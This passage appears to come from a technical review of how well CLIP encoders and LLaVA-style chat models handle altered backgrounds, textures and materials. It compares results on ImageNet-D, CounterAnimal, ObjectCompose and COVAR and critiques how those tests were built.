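*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) provides a more direct test. It compares two encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14-336 and Google's SigLIP, with six LLaVA-type chat models on ImageNet-D. Each chat model joins one of the encoders to one of three language models. The encoders and chat models chose from the same four names for each image, the true class and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage scores when the wrong options were the three that CLIP ViT-L/14-336 ranked highest.

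| Encoder | Language model | Background | Texture | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | none | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | Mistral | 37 | 25 | 35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | Llama 2 | 49 | 30 | 32 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | Vicuna 7B | 57 | 42 | 45 |
| SigLIP | none | 69 | 65 | 67 |
| SigLIP | Mistral | 46 | 36 | 34 |
| SigLIP | Llama 2 | 62 | 48 | 48 |
| SigLIP | Vicuna 7B | 59 | 44 | 52 |

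The encoder accounts for some of the chat models' failures, but a large part arises in the connector and the language model or in the way they were trained. Averaged over the three attributes, SigLIP alone beats CLIP alone by 53 points, while chat models built on SigLIP beat those built on CLIP by fewer than nine. If chat models only inherited their encoder's mistakes, the second gap should be much larger. With the CLIP encoder, changing the language model from Mistral to Vicuna raises the average by 16 points, a larger effect than changing the encoder.

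SigLIP alone also does better than every chat model that uses it, so those chat models fail to use information their encoder captures. *NEMO* (2024) tested chat models on objects with altered attributes and also found that they did worse than their own encoders. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) used a similar question format for closely related classes, where the wrong answers were the three incorrect labels that CLIP scored as most similar to each photograph. CLIP models also far outperformed chat models built on such encoders in that test.

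With the CLIP encoder the result is reversed, and the chat models average 39% against 14% for CLIP alone. Tu and colleagues suggest that the language model's knowledge helps to separate classes that CLIP confuses, which may be true, but the comparison is biased against CLIP. ImageNet-D contains only images that this encoder got wrong, and the wrong options are the ones it is most likely to choose, so almost any system that makes different errors will score higher. The printed question also lists the true class as option A, with no mention of shuffling, which could help a chat model but makes no difference to CLIP. Strictly, CLIP should score zero, and as with the earlier re-tests of surrogates, a change in the class names or captions may explain the 14%.

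### The same pictures with easier wrong answers

Tu and colleagues repeated the test on the same pictures, with wrong options chosen by a ResNet-50 instead of CLIP. The chat model that combines CLIP with Vicuna scored 92% on background, 91% on texture and 89% on material, compared with 57%, 42% and 45% with CLIP's wrong options. Changing the three wrong options raised its accuracy by 35 to 49 points, more than the drop Zhang and colleagues measured for any chat model between ImageNet and ImageNet-D.

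CLIP ViT-L/14-336 also recovered, to 95% on texture and 92% on material, even though it helped to select these pictures by getting them wrong. This implies that CLIP's preferred wrong answer is rarely among the three that the ResNet-50 ranks as most likely. The two kinds of network fail on the same pictures but usually give different wrong names, at least for texture and material.

The choice of wrong options has a similar effect on ordinary photographs. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, on 625 ImageNet photographs. With four options and the wrong ones drawn at random, it scored 99.62%. When the wrong options were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the true one, it scored 90.66%. It scored 74.69% when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes. The researchers repeated the multiple-choice test with the options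 in different orders.

An ImageNet-D score for a chat model therefore means little without knowing how the wrong options were chosen. LLaVA-1.5's 71.95% measures how often it avoids a particular mistake made by CLIP ViT-L/14. It is a poor guide to how often the model would misname a knitted backpack if asked what the object was, with no options given.

### Background against texture and material

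The LLaVA models score lower on images with changed texture or material than on those with changed background. The difference is six points for both texture and material with LLaVA-1.5, and 12 points for texture and 17 for material with the original LLaVA. For the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT, it is 22 points for texture and 15 for material. MiniGPT-4's three scores are within 0.7 points of each other.

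Most CLIP models and label-trained classifiers show the opposite order on the same images, scoring lowest on background. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, shown in the table above, each encoder alone has nearly the same accuracy on all three attributes, with at most four points between them. All six chat models do best on background and score 10 to 19 points lower on texture. The extra difficulty with texture therefore appears after the encoder, for both CLIP and SigLIP.

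One likely reason for the gap is that the wrong options are easier to rule out for background images than for texture images. CLIP's wrong answers for background images tend to fit the scene, so a chat model that has to name the main object can often reject them. The picture of the bench in the pool, for example, contains no swimming trunks. For the freckled spatula, the wrong option is another kitchen utensil, so ignoring the background doesn't help. If this is right, the gap reflects how plausible the wrong options are as well as how much each attribute disturbs the model. Neither group of researchers tested this, but a first test could give the texture images random wrong options from the same list of classes.

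MiniGPT-4's even scores are harder to explain. Its encoder may handle unusual surfaces better, or the model may tend to pick the first option when its confidence is low, which would pull its scores on difficult pictures towards a common level. It also scores 69.88% on Stylized-ImageNet, close to its three ImageNet-D scores.

Stylized-ImageNet, whose images were not selected for being hard, also gives some evidence about texture. All the chat models except the original LLaVA do worse on it than on ImageNet-D as a whole. LLaVA-1.5, for example, gets 64.14% on Stylized-ImageNet and 71.95% on ImageNet-D. Texture may not be the only cause of the lower scores, because style transfer repaints the entire picture and can blur the object's outline. Tests on other images, designed around texture and material, are better suited to isolating their effect on chat models.

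### LLaVA-NeXT and later models

LLaVA-NeXT is newer than LLaVA-1.5 and, as Zhang and colleagues note, beats it on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions about images. But on ImageNet-D, the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT, the only one listed in the main paper, scores 64.76%, about seven points below LLaVA-1.5's 71.95%. The supplement adds a LLaVA-NeXT version that uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 13B, and scores 72.90%, slightly above LLaVA-1.5.

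The 13B version of LLaVA-NeXT's small lead over LLaVA-1.5 depends on the mix of images, 78% of which are background images. It scores 2.6 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on background but 2.7 lower on texture and 6.7 lower on material. If each attribute counted equally, LLaVA-1.5 would lead by 69.2% to 67.0%. Both versions of LLaVA-NeXT are worse than LLaVA-1.5 on texture and material, although the 13B version's loss on texture is within sampling error.

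The larger language model, Hermes-Yi, did worse than the smaller one, Vicuna, on all three attributes. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models come from different families and Tu and colleagues found large differences between language models of roughly equal size.

The study by Tu and colleagues seems to be the only later published test of chat models on ImageNet-D. They released it in October 2024 and revised it a year later, but the chat models they tested use language models from 2023. Newer open chat models often have other encoders. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* lists SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and InternViT, none of which was a surrogate for ImageNet-D. A current model might therefore score higher partly because nobody selected the images to fool its encoder. To find out whether unusual textures and materials still cause errors, a tester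 would need to use current encoders to select new hard images and wrong options, and include plain pictures of the same objects for comparison.

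## Removing the background from ImageNet-D images

If a strange background causes CLIP's errors, removing it should fix them. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-D's background images with a method called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 17.6% of the original images correctly. When OCCAM isolated the object, accuracy rose to 60.4%, or 68.0% when the method used the true label to decide which part of the image to keep. The background therefore seems to matter a great deal, although OCCAM changes more than the background and ImageNet-D contains only images that this same model had failed on.

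### How OCCAM isolates the object

OCCAM needs no training of its own, because it combines existing models in five steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions and produces a mask for each. The main experiments use HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation), and a second set uses FT-Dinosaur, which splits every image into five regions.
2. OCCAM discards masks that are probably not objects. These are masks that cover less than 0.1% of the image, break up into more than 30 pieces, or cover at least six of eight points on the border (the corners and the midpoints of the sides).
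3. For each remaining mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to a square around the region, and resizes the square to the size that the encoder expects.
4. CLIP encodes each of these pictures and compares it with the captions for the dataset's classes, as in ordinary zero-shot classification.
5. OCCAM chooses one region, and CLIP's answer for that region becomes the answer for the whole image.

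The last step matters most for interpreting the scores. Rubinstein and colleagues compare two ways of choosing. One uses the true class *y* and takes the region *x* to which CLIP gives the highest probability of being *y*. The other uses no label. It takes the region on which *M* models are, on average, most certain, whatever class they have in mind:

$$x_{\text{true label}} = \arg\max_x\, p_y(x), \qquad x_{\text{label-free}} = \arg\min_x\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} H\big(p_k(x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

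*H* is the entropy of a model's probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one class. Suppose CLIP gives "bench" a probability of 70% on the region with the bench, and "swimming trunks" 90% on the region with a towel beside it. The true-label choice is the bench region, which gives the correct answer, while the label-free choice is the towel region, which gives the wrong one.

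The true-label choice can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct label. It gives an approximate upper bound on how well a better way of finding the object could do with the same masks. The label-free choice uses five CLIP-style models of the same size as ViT-L/14, with weights from OpenAI and from three other training datasets. Four of the five were not used to select ImageNet-D, so CLIP relies partly on outside models to find the object, though not to name it.

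### Accuracy with and without the background

The table gives accuracy on the background images in percentages.

| Model | Masks from | Original image | Label-free choice | True-label choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | HQES | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | FT-Dinosaur | 17.6 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| AlphaCLIP | HQES | 23.5 | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| AlphaCLIP | FT-Dinosaur | 23.5 | 40.7 | 49.1 |
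| SigLIP | HQES | 59.4 | – | 78.5 |
| SigLIP | FT-Dinosaur | 59.4 | – | 71.5 |

AlphaCLIP is a version of CLIP that accepts a mask as an extra input channel. The mask marks the region of interest but leaves the background visible. The paper does not state which label choice produced SigLIP's masked scores, but they are probably true-label results, because the CLIP scores beside them are.

The paper compares SigLIP's 78.5% accuracy with 73.3% for the chat model LLaVA-1.5 and presents the difference as evidence that masking helps. But LLaVA-1.5 took an easier test with only two choices, while SigLIP had to choose from the full list of classes, although the true label was apparently used to locate the object.

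### How much of the gain comes from the background

With the label-free choice, masking cuts ViT-L/14's error rate by about half, from 82.4% to 39.6%. Part of that improvement would probably have happened without deleting any background.

Because Zhang and colleagues chose images that ViT-L/14 got wrong, almost any change to them, even a harmless one, will turn some near-misses into correct answers. On ImageNet-9, the older set with pasted backgrounds, CLIP already gets 91.9%. The label-free version of OCCAM lowers this to 88.6%, although the true-label version raises it to 95.2%. Masking evidently causes some errors as well as fixing others, but the new errors hardly lower accuracy on ImageNet-D, where few answers were correct to begin with.

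SigLIP provides a fairer test because its failures were not used to select the images. Masking raises its accuracy by 19 points, compared with 50 for CLIP under the true-label choice. SigLIP had fewer errors to correct, and the difference is smaller as a share of errors, with masking removing 47% of SigLIP's and 61% of CLIP's.

Cropping also makes a small bench fill the frame, which could help CLIP even if the water around it were still visible. The paper does not include a control that applies the same crop but keeps the background. AlphaCLIP provides partial evidence, because it receives the whole picture with the object at its original size and still gains 21 points with the label-free choice and 30 with the true label. Rubinstein and colleagues attribute its smaller gain to the background that remains in view. The lack of enlargement would explain it equally well, and AlphaCLIP's encoder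 also differs from CLIP's.

Using the true label to choose a region can bias the result, because the chosen region may resemble the right class without containing the object. The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird cut-outs pasted onto land and water scenes, and found that the method picked something other than the bird in five of 100 randomly chosen images. Accuracy for the worst-scoring group of birds was 96.0%, against 96.7% with the correct masks. The bias therefore seems small on Waterbirds, where each image has one pasted bird, but it could be larger on ImageNet-D, whose scenes may contain several objects. The 60.4% obtained without labels avoids this bias, so it is the better figure to quote for CLIP.

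Even with help from the true label, CLIP misclassifies 32% of the images. Poor masks account for some of these failures, as accuracy is ten points lower with FT-Dinosaur's masks than with those from HQES. But SigLIP gets 78.5% right with HQES regions, so for at least a tenth of the images, SigLIP could identify the object from an HQES region and CLIP could not. The image generator also drew each object together with its surroundings, so a bench in a pool may keep an odd shape or colour after the water is masked out. Some of the remaining failures may be due to wrong labels, which masking cannot correct.

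### Why CLIP does not start at zero

ViT-L/14 is a surrogate model, so it should get none of the original images right. But its accuracy on them is 17.6%, or about 660 of the 3,764 images, which is far too many to explain by rounding or an occasional error.

The simplest explanation for this would be a shorter class list, but the wrong answers printed for CLIP follow ObjectNet's naming style, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues already used the 113 shared classes. The captions differ slightly because Rubinstein and colleagues used the template "A photo of X", with no article before the class name.

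A surrogate is unusually sensitive to details as small as a missing article, so this omission could explain why 660 images changed from wrong to right. The 3.5 points that CLIP ViT-B/32 gained in Sahota's re-test are a net figure, because the model may have lost some right answers while gaining others. ViT-L/14 had no right answers to lose, so no losses could offset its gains.

Neither paper gives enough detail to settle the matter, but accuracy for each class would help. If most of the 660 images belonged to a few classes with altered names, the wording would be responsible. If they were spread evenly, it would be more likely that the model only narrowly misclassifies many ImageNet-D images, so that any small change can alter its prediction. The gain from masking would then be due more to how the images were selected and less to their backgrounds. The gain itself does not depend on which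 explanation is right, provided that Rubinstein and colleagues used the same captions for the original and masked images.

### Real animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Photographs give a different result. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. The set covers 45 ImageNet classes and divides each into an easy group and a hard group with different backgrounds. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow in the easy group and on grass in the hard group.

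To build the set, the researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, and kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. The model correctly identified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

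Wang and colleagues interpret the gap between the groups as a measure of how much a model relies on the background. They also argue that CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from test sets designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 85.4% on the easy group and 70.3% on the hard one, a gap of 15 points. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels scores about the same on the easy group (85.0%) but loses only ten points on the hard one. This supports the claim that CLIP has no general advantage, although the groups were chosen using a CLIP model. Not all ImageNet-trained networks have small gaps, since ResNet-50 also loses 15 points.

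When choosing from 20 easily confused names, the chat models MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 had smaller gaps of 8.3 and 10.0 points, but their accuracy was also far lower. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, losing a quarter of its correct answers, while ViT-L/14 lost less than a fifth.

If the background caused the whole gap, removing it from both groups should bring the gap close to zero. Rubinstein and colleagues did this, and the table gives their results in percentage points.

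| Model | Masks from | Original gap | Label-free choice | True-label choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | HQES | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | FT-Dinosaur | 15.0 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| AlphaCLIP | HQES | 17.0 | 16.4 | 15.2 |

More than half of CLIP's gap remains with the better masks. The gap barely changes for two other CLIP-style models, staying at about ten points for the one trained on the DataComp dataset and six points for the one trained on DFN-5B. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are roughly eight to ten points harder for reasons other than the background.

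This is plausible because of how Wang and colleagues formed the groups. They sorted the photographs by background and then chose the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy, so anything else that varies with the background entered the comparison. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. Removing the background leaves that difference in pose. Chance also helped some classes meet the threshold for inclusion. The groups average about 145 photographs, and at 70% accuracy the difference in accuracy between two groups of that size has a standard error of about five points, which is as large as the threshold. But chance cannot explain the average gap of 30 points for the model used to select the groups.

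The remaining 8.5 points measure the other causes only roughly. Masks can leave traces of the scene, such as snow on fur or a waterline across a swan. With the true-label choice, a patch of snow could even count as evidence for a polar bear, though the label-free choice leaves nearly the same gap. The 6.5 points that disappeared may not all be due to the background, because the crop also equalises the size of the animals. Size probably matters less here than on ImageNet-D, since Wang and colleagues had removed photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the frame.

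CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP does worse on certain groups of animal photographs, and that the background accounts for perhaps two-fifths of the gap for ViT-L/14. Researchers still use it to test for background bias. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its datasets for removing unwanted concepts from image vectors. A method that removed all background information from those vectors could still leave much of the gap.

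A gap between groups measures reliance on the background only if the groups are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange with photographs taken for other purposes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) partly addresses this by combining every background with all 33 of its classes. Keeping the same photographed object and replacing only the background matches the groups more closely.

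## ObjectCompose: photographs with regenerated backgrounds

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to redraw the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs while keeping the object. Seven CLIP models averaged 77.43% accuracy on 1,000 of the original photographs. Their average fell to 71.49% when the new background followed a description of the original scene, and to 58.88% when the new background was textured.

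The texture in this test is behind the object, not on it as in ImageNet-D, so even the textured images are tests of background.

### Redrawing everything but the object

The method combines three existing models. FastSAM, a segmentation model, takes the photograph and the class name and outlines the object with a mask. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the scene. A version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture) takes the photograph, the mask and a text prompt, and fills the area outside the object.

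The inpainting model starts from random noise and removes it in 20 steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no text}} + 7.5\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{no text}})$$

Both estimates use the photograph and the mask, so the generator draws the new background to fit around the object. The factor of 7.5 makes the generator follow the prompt closely. A CLIP text encoder converts the prompt into vectors for the generator, which makes the results for CLIP harder to interpret.

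Malik and colleagues used four kinds of prompt:

- Class label: "This is a picture of a [class]".
- Caption: BLIP-2's description of the original photograph.
- Colour: a "vivid" red, green, blue or colourful background.
- Texture: four wordings, which ask for plain, intricate, colourful or distorted textures in the background.

The photographs came from about 30,000 ImageNet validation images that seven ImageNet-trained networks classified correctly at a high rate. The researchers removed images in which the object and its background were hard to tell apart, such as a mountain tent with a mountain behind it, and then images with poor masks. This left 5,505 photographs from 582 classes. The main comparison uses 1,000 of these, two from each of 500 classes.

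### Matching scenes, colours and patterns

The table shows percentage accuracy on the 1,000-image set, averaged over seven models in each column. MiniGPT-4's encoder belongs to the EVA-CLIP family, which uses a version of CLIP's training procedure modified to stay stable on very large datasets.

| Background | CLIP | EVA-CLIP | ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 77.43 | 91.74 | 97.71 |
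| Class label | 81.59 | 91.66 | 94.70 |
| Caption | 71.49 | 83.97 | 91.08 |
| Colour (worst prompt) | 59.14 | 80.55 | 83.37 |
| Texture (worst prompt) | 58.88 | 80.10 | 81.55 |

Backgrounds that follow the caption lower accuracy by six to eight points in all three groups. Textured backgrounds lower it by 18.6 points for CLIP, 11.6 for EVA-CLIP and 16.2 for the ImageNet-trained networks. Because the groups start from different accuracies, a better comparison is the share of correct answers lost, which is about 24% for CLIP, 13% for EVA-CLIP and 17% for the ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP's advantage on sketches and odd viewpoints does not extend to these images.

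EVA-CLIP's smaller loss is partly due to which models are in each group. The two ViT-B/16 models have closer losses, at 21% for CLIP and 17% for EVA-CLIP.

Backgrounds with strange colours and patterns clearly harm the models' performance more than plausible scenes do. Malik and colleagues' results for each prompt, on the full set of 5,505 photographs, help to explain why.

| Background | CLIP | ImageNet-trained |
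|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 79.12 | 98.25 |
| Caption | 72.22 | 92.13 |
| Red | 64.49 | 87.72 |
| Green | 65.49 | 87.94 |
| Blue | 65.03 | 87.82 |
| Colourful | 61.18 | 85.19 |
| Textures | 66.67 | 88.96 |
| Intricate textures | 65.69 | 86.57 |
| Colourful textures | 60.78 | 83.85 |
| Distorted textures | 59.79 | 80.23 |

ObjectCompose also tests the original photographs with the background masked out. CLIP's average accuracy is then 65.33%, almost the same as with a red, green or blue background. A single colour therefore seems to hurt CLIP mainly because it removes the original scene, not because the colour suggests a wrong answer. Only the colourful and distorted backgrounds reduce accuracy more than masking does, by another four to six points.

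CLIP uses the original background to classify photographs, so losing it matters. When Malik and colleagues masked the object and kept the original background, CLIP still named the right class for 20.10% of the photographs. The outline of the masked object may have helped, since CLIP also got about 6% right when the masked object was surrounded by a coloured background.

Other models depend on ordinary backgrounds to a similar extent. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects cut from ImageNet photographs on black, white and noise backgrounds, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points.

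The captions in ObjectCompose describe the scene each object came from, so its plausible backgrounds also match the object. It therefore does not show that patterns hurt models more than an odd but natural scene, such as a swimming pool behind a bench. *Concept Regions Matter* comes closer to testing this, since its COVAR test set puts objects in named settings such as snow and desert.

Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects into real scenes after removing the original object. They ranked the scenes by how much the removed object's class differed from the new object's, as measured by the internal weights of ten ImageNet classifiers. From the most similar to the most dissimilar pairings, 35 models lost about 9 to 19 points, and CLIP followed the same trend. A badly matched natural scene may hurt performance as much as a pattern does.

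Object detectors may miss more objects against natural scenes than against solid colours or smooth noise. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) replaced the backgrounds in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The number of missed objects rose by an average of 13% on solid colours and 32% on smooth noise, and by 90% to 227% on natural scenes, depending on the detector. The natural-scene test used a different selection of photographs, so its figures are not directly comparable with the other two. Detection also differs from classification because a detector must find an object as well as name it.

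### What the choice of prompts and photographs does to the drop

The main table gives results for only the most damaging colour prompt and the most damaging texture prompt, so it overstates the effect of a typical one. On the full set, "distorted textures" lowers CLIP's accuracy by 19.3 points, but the average drop over the four texture prompts is 15.9. For the ImageNet-trained networks, the figures are 18.0 and 13.3. The ranking stays the same, because even the mildest texture prompt lowers CLIP's accuracy by more than 12 points, while the caption lowers it by seven.

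Comparing edited pictures with the original photographs can also overstate the effect of the new scene, because editing may introduce flaws of its own. The caption images went through the same generator, so comparing the textured images with them removes some of the effect of those flaws. On the 1,000-image set, CLIP scores 12.6 points lower on the textured images than on the caption images, the ImageNet-trained networks 9.5 lower and EVA-CLIP only 3.9 lower. Captions are an imperfect control, because many of them probably name the object and so lead the generator to draw related things.

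The choice of photographs makes the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet-trained networks less certain. The seven networks in the right-hand column were also used to select the photographs, so their accuracy had to start near 100% and could only fall. This probably did not inflate their drop by much. Six other ImageNet-trained networks, from the DeiT and ConvNeXt families, were not used in the selection and still averaged 98% to 99% on the originals. Textured backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the DeiT networks by 17 points and that of the ConvNeXt networks by ten.

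A bias in the other direction is harder to rule out. The selection favours photographs that ImageNet-trained networks classify easily, so those networks may have had a wide margin of confidence before the background changed. CLIP was not used to select the photographs and may have been close to misclassifying many of them. A fairer test would select photographs that both kinds of model classify correctly with similar confidence.

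Malik and colleagues do not report human accuracy on the edited images, and they acknowledge that a textured background can camouflage the object. Camouflage was probably uncommon, since FastSAM, when run again, found nearly the same outline as before in 91% of the textured images, compared with 70% of the caption images. Two outlines count as nearly the same if the area they share is at least 80% of the area they cover together.

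Malik and colleagues also tested captions that mentioned the background. EVA-CLIP's E/14+ model scored 95.84% on the original photographs and 88.33% on colourful backgrounds, but 92.95% on the latter when every caption described the background, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background". They conclude that the generator had not filled the scenes with objects from other classes. The result also suggests that much of this model's loss came from captions that fitted the new pictures badly, since accuracy rose when only the wording changed. They do not report the same test for OpenAI's CLIP models, which lose more accuracy.

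Backgrounds optimised to cause errors lower the averages much further, to 32.87% for CLIP, 64.19% for EVA-CLIP and 21.65% for the ImageNet-trained networks.

### Testing CLIP with a generator that CLIP steers

CLIP gains 4.2 points when the background prompt is the class name, while EVA-CLIP stays about the same and the ImageNet-trained networks lose three points. Malik and colleagues suggest that the generator's CLIP text encoder could be the reason. The generator draws surroundings to match the encoder's vectors for "This is a picture of a black swan", and CLIP then compares the image with a very similar caption.

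A simpler explanation is that these backgrounds contain evidence of the class that any model can use. A generator asked for a black swan might draw a lake or a second swan. With the original object masked out, CLIP's accuracy on the class-label backgrounds was 34.59%, about 14 points higher than on the original backgrounds. DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions, gained about 16 points in the same test, from 38.98% to 54.70%. CLIP's text encoder cannot explain that gain, because DINOv2 has no connection with it. But CLIP's gain was larger relative to its lower starting accuracy, so CLIP may still have some special advantage.

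On the full set of images, CLIP may have been the only group to improve because it had the most room to do so. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder improved from 73.06% to 78.87%, and the one with ViT-L/14 only from 88.61% to 89.41%. The ImageNet-trained networks were already above 98%.

The paper's description of its experiments names Stable Diffusion version 2, but its reproducibility statement lists version 1 weights. Version 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, while version 2 uses one from a separately trained CLIP-style model. If the researchers used version 1, the model that gained the least, ViT-L/14, shared its text encoder with the generator.

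Even if the text encoder explains little of this gain, it can bias any test of CLIP that relies on such a generator, including ImageNet-D, in either direction. When the prompt names the object, the generator draws the picture towards what a CLIP-style encoder associates with that name, which could make the object easier for CLIP to recognise. This may have contributed to ViT-L/14's high accuracy on the unfiltered ImageNet-D pool. A prompt that names only a colour or texture draws the picture towards captions about those features. This might distract CLIP more than a model that learned without text, in which case the test would exaggerate CLIP's drop in accuracy.

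The generator can also hide failures. If its text encoder barely distinguishes a ladle from a spoon, it may draw a spoon when asked for a ladle, and a CLIP model with the same confusion may call the spoon a ladle and be marked right. It would help to test the same images on models trained without text, as Malik and colleagues did with DINOv2, and to repeat the experiment with a generator whose text encoder is unrelated to CLIP, which they did not do.

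### ImageNet-E, LANCE and damaged objects

Two editing methods from 2023 lower accuracy by very different amounts on the same 1,000 photographs. One of them, ImageNet-E, uses existing object masks and a diffusion model to make the background's texture simpler or more complex. Malik and colleagues re-tested it at two settings, which lowered average accuracy by 3.6 and 4.1 points for CLIP and by 2.2 and 2.5 points for the ImageNet-trained networks. These losses are smaller than those from ObjectCompose's caption backgrounds, but they are weak evidence of how CLIP would perform on stranger backgrounds, because ImageNet-E can change the surroundings only in limited ways.

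*LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to alter a caption of the photograph, then generates a new version of the picture to match. When Malik and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by 17.7 points for CLIP, 15.4 for EVA-CLIP and 12.3 for the ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP's drop was almost as large as with ObjectCompose's textures, although LANCE's pictures are meant to look realistic.

However, LANCE has no mask to protect the object, so an instruction about the background can change the object too. Malik and colleagues checked for this by masking the backgrounds of the original and LANCE images, leaving only the objects visible. The ImageNet-trained networks averaged 84.35% on the original objects and 71.57% on the edited ones. This 12.8-point difference is as large as the drop on the unmasked images, so damage to the object could account for that entire drop.

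The researchers do not say whether they drew new masks for the edited images. If they reused the old ones and LANCE had moved or reshaped an object, the mask would have cut off part of it and made the damage look worse. They ran the check only on ImageNet-trained networks, so it is unknown how much of CLIP's 17.7 points comes from damaged objects.

ObjectCompose needs the same check, which the paper does not report. Its masks protect the object better, but Stable Diffusion compresses and reconstructs the whole photograph, which can alter fine detail inside the mask. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the generator sometimes extends small objects into the background. They reduced this problem by keeping photographs with large objects and slightly enlarging the masks. Masking the new backgrounds and comparing CLIP's accuracy with its 65.33% on the original objects would show how much damage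 to the objects remained.

### Checks for newer image editors

Image editors have improved a great deal since 2024, but no published test of CLIP appears to use backgrounds from a newer editor and also filter out images in which the object was altered. The closest is *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026). They used multimodal language models to generate sequences of pictures of pets, flowers and food in which a property such as colour, background or texture changes gradually. With these sequences they checked a mathematical method that predicts from captions how far such a change can go before CLIP gives a different answer. When the background behind a pet changed, the method's estimate of how much of the change would leave CLIP's answer the same was off by 7.3 percentage points on average.

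That figure measures the quality of the prediction, not an accuracy drop. Yang and colleagues warn that generated sequences can contain artefacts, but in their main text they describe no step for rejecting pictures in which the animal itself has changed.

Researchers who edit images for other purposes have developed such steps. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses two newer editors, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, to test whether chat models explain their answers truthfully. A detector and a segmentation model first mark the region the edit should change. Software then measures changes in colour, edges and local structure, and accepts the edit only if enough has changed inside the region and little outside it. In a test of backgrounds, the region would be everything except the object, which would have to stay the same.

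*RoboStressBench* (2026), a test of chat models on scenes for robots, relies more on instructions and human checks. To add clutter, it draws a box around the object and tells the editor to leave its contents unchanged, though the editor may not comply. For edits described only in words, annotators inspect the result and correct the marked position if the object has moved.

Screening can discard a large part of what a generator produces. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate whole scenes with unusual combinations of objects, then used detection models to check for missing or unrequested ones. Only 44.6% of the images entered the final test set. But *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) found that a stronger filtering model rejected more edited images while only slightly improving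 a CLIP-based score of the edits.

Another approach is to measure the damage that editing does, as *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) did for cut-and-paste pictures. Li pasted 800 objects back onto their own photographs and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Six of the 20 ImageNet classifiers in the test group failed this check on a new set of photographs, even though every object was in its original surroundings.

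The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% when Li randomly assigned each kind of object a kind of background. They averaged 43.7% with the assignment that a separate group of classifiers had found hardest, which put airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Both sets of pictures used the same objects and backgrounds in different combinations, so the 6.6-point difference is better evidence of a background effect than a comparison with unedited photographs would be.

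## COVAR: eighteen CLIP-style models on twenty backgrounds

COVAR (Controlled Variants) is a set of edited ImageNet photographs in which every object appears against the same 20 backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi built it for *Concept Regions Matter* and tested 18 CLIP-style models on it. New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 points, and shrinking the object as well removed about half of the remaining correct answers. The researchers also traced each error to a region of the picture and attributed only 15.6% of the errors on new backgrounds mainly to the background.

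### How the images were made

The researchers had GPT-4o choose 33 ImageNet classes that differ in appearance, among them zebra, slug, pretzel, submarine and studio couch. They used 50 photographs of each. GPT-4o also proposed the 20 backgrounds, which include a railway track, a desert, a living room, a calm ocean and a city at night. The researchers then gave each photograph to an image editor called Emu2, with a description of the new setting and an instruction to keep the subject intact. This produced 33 × 50 × 20 = 33,000 images.

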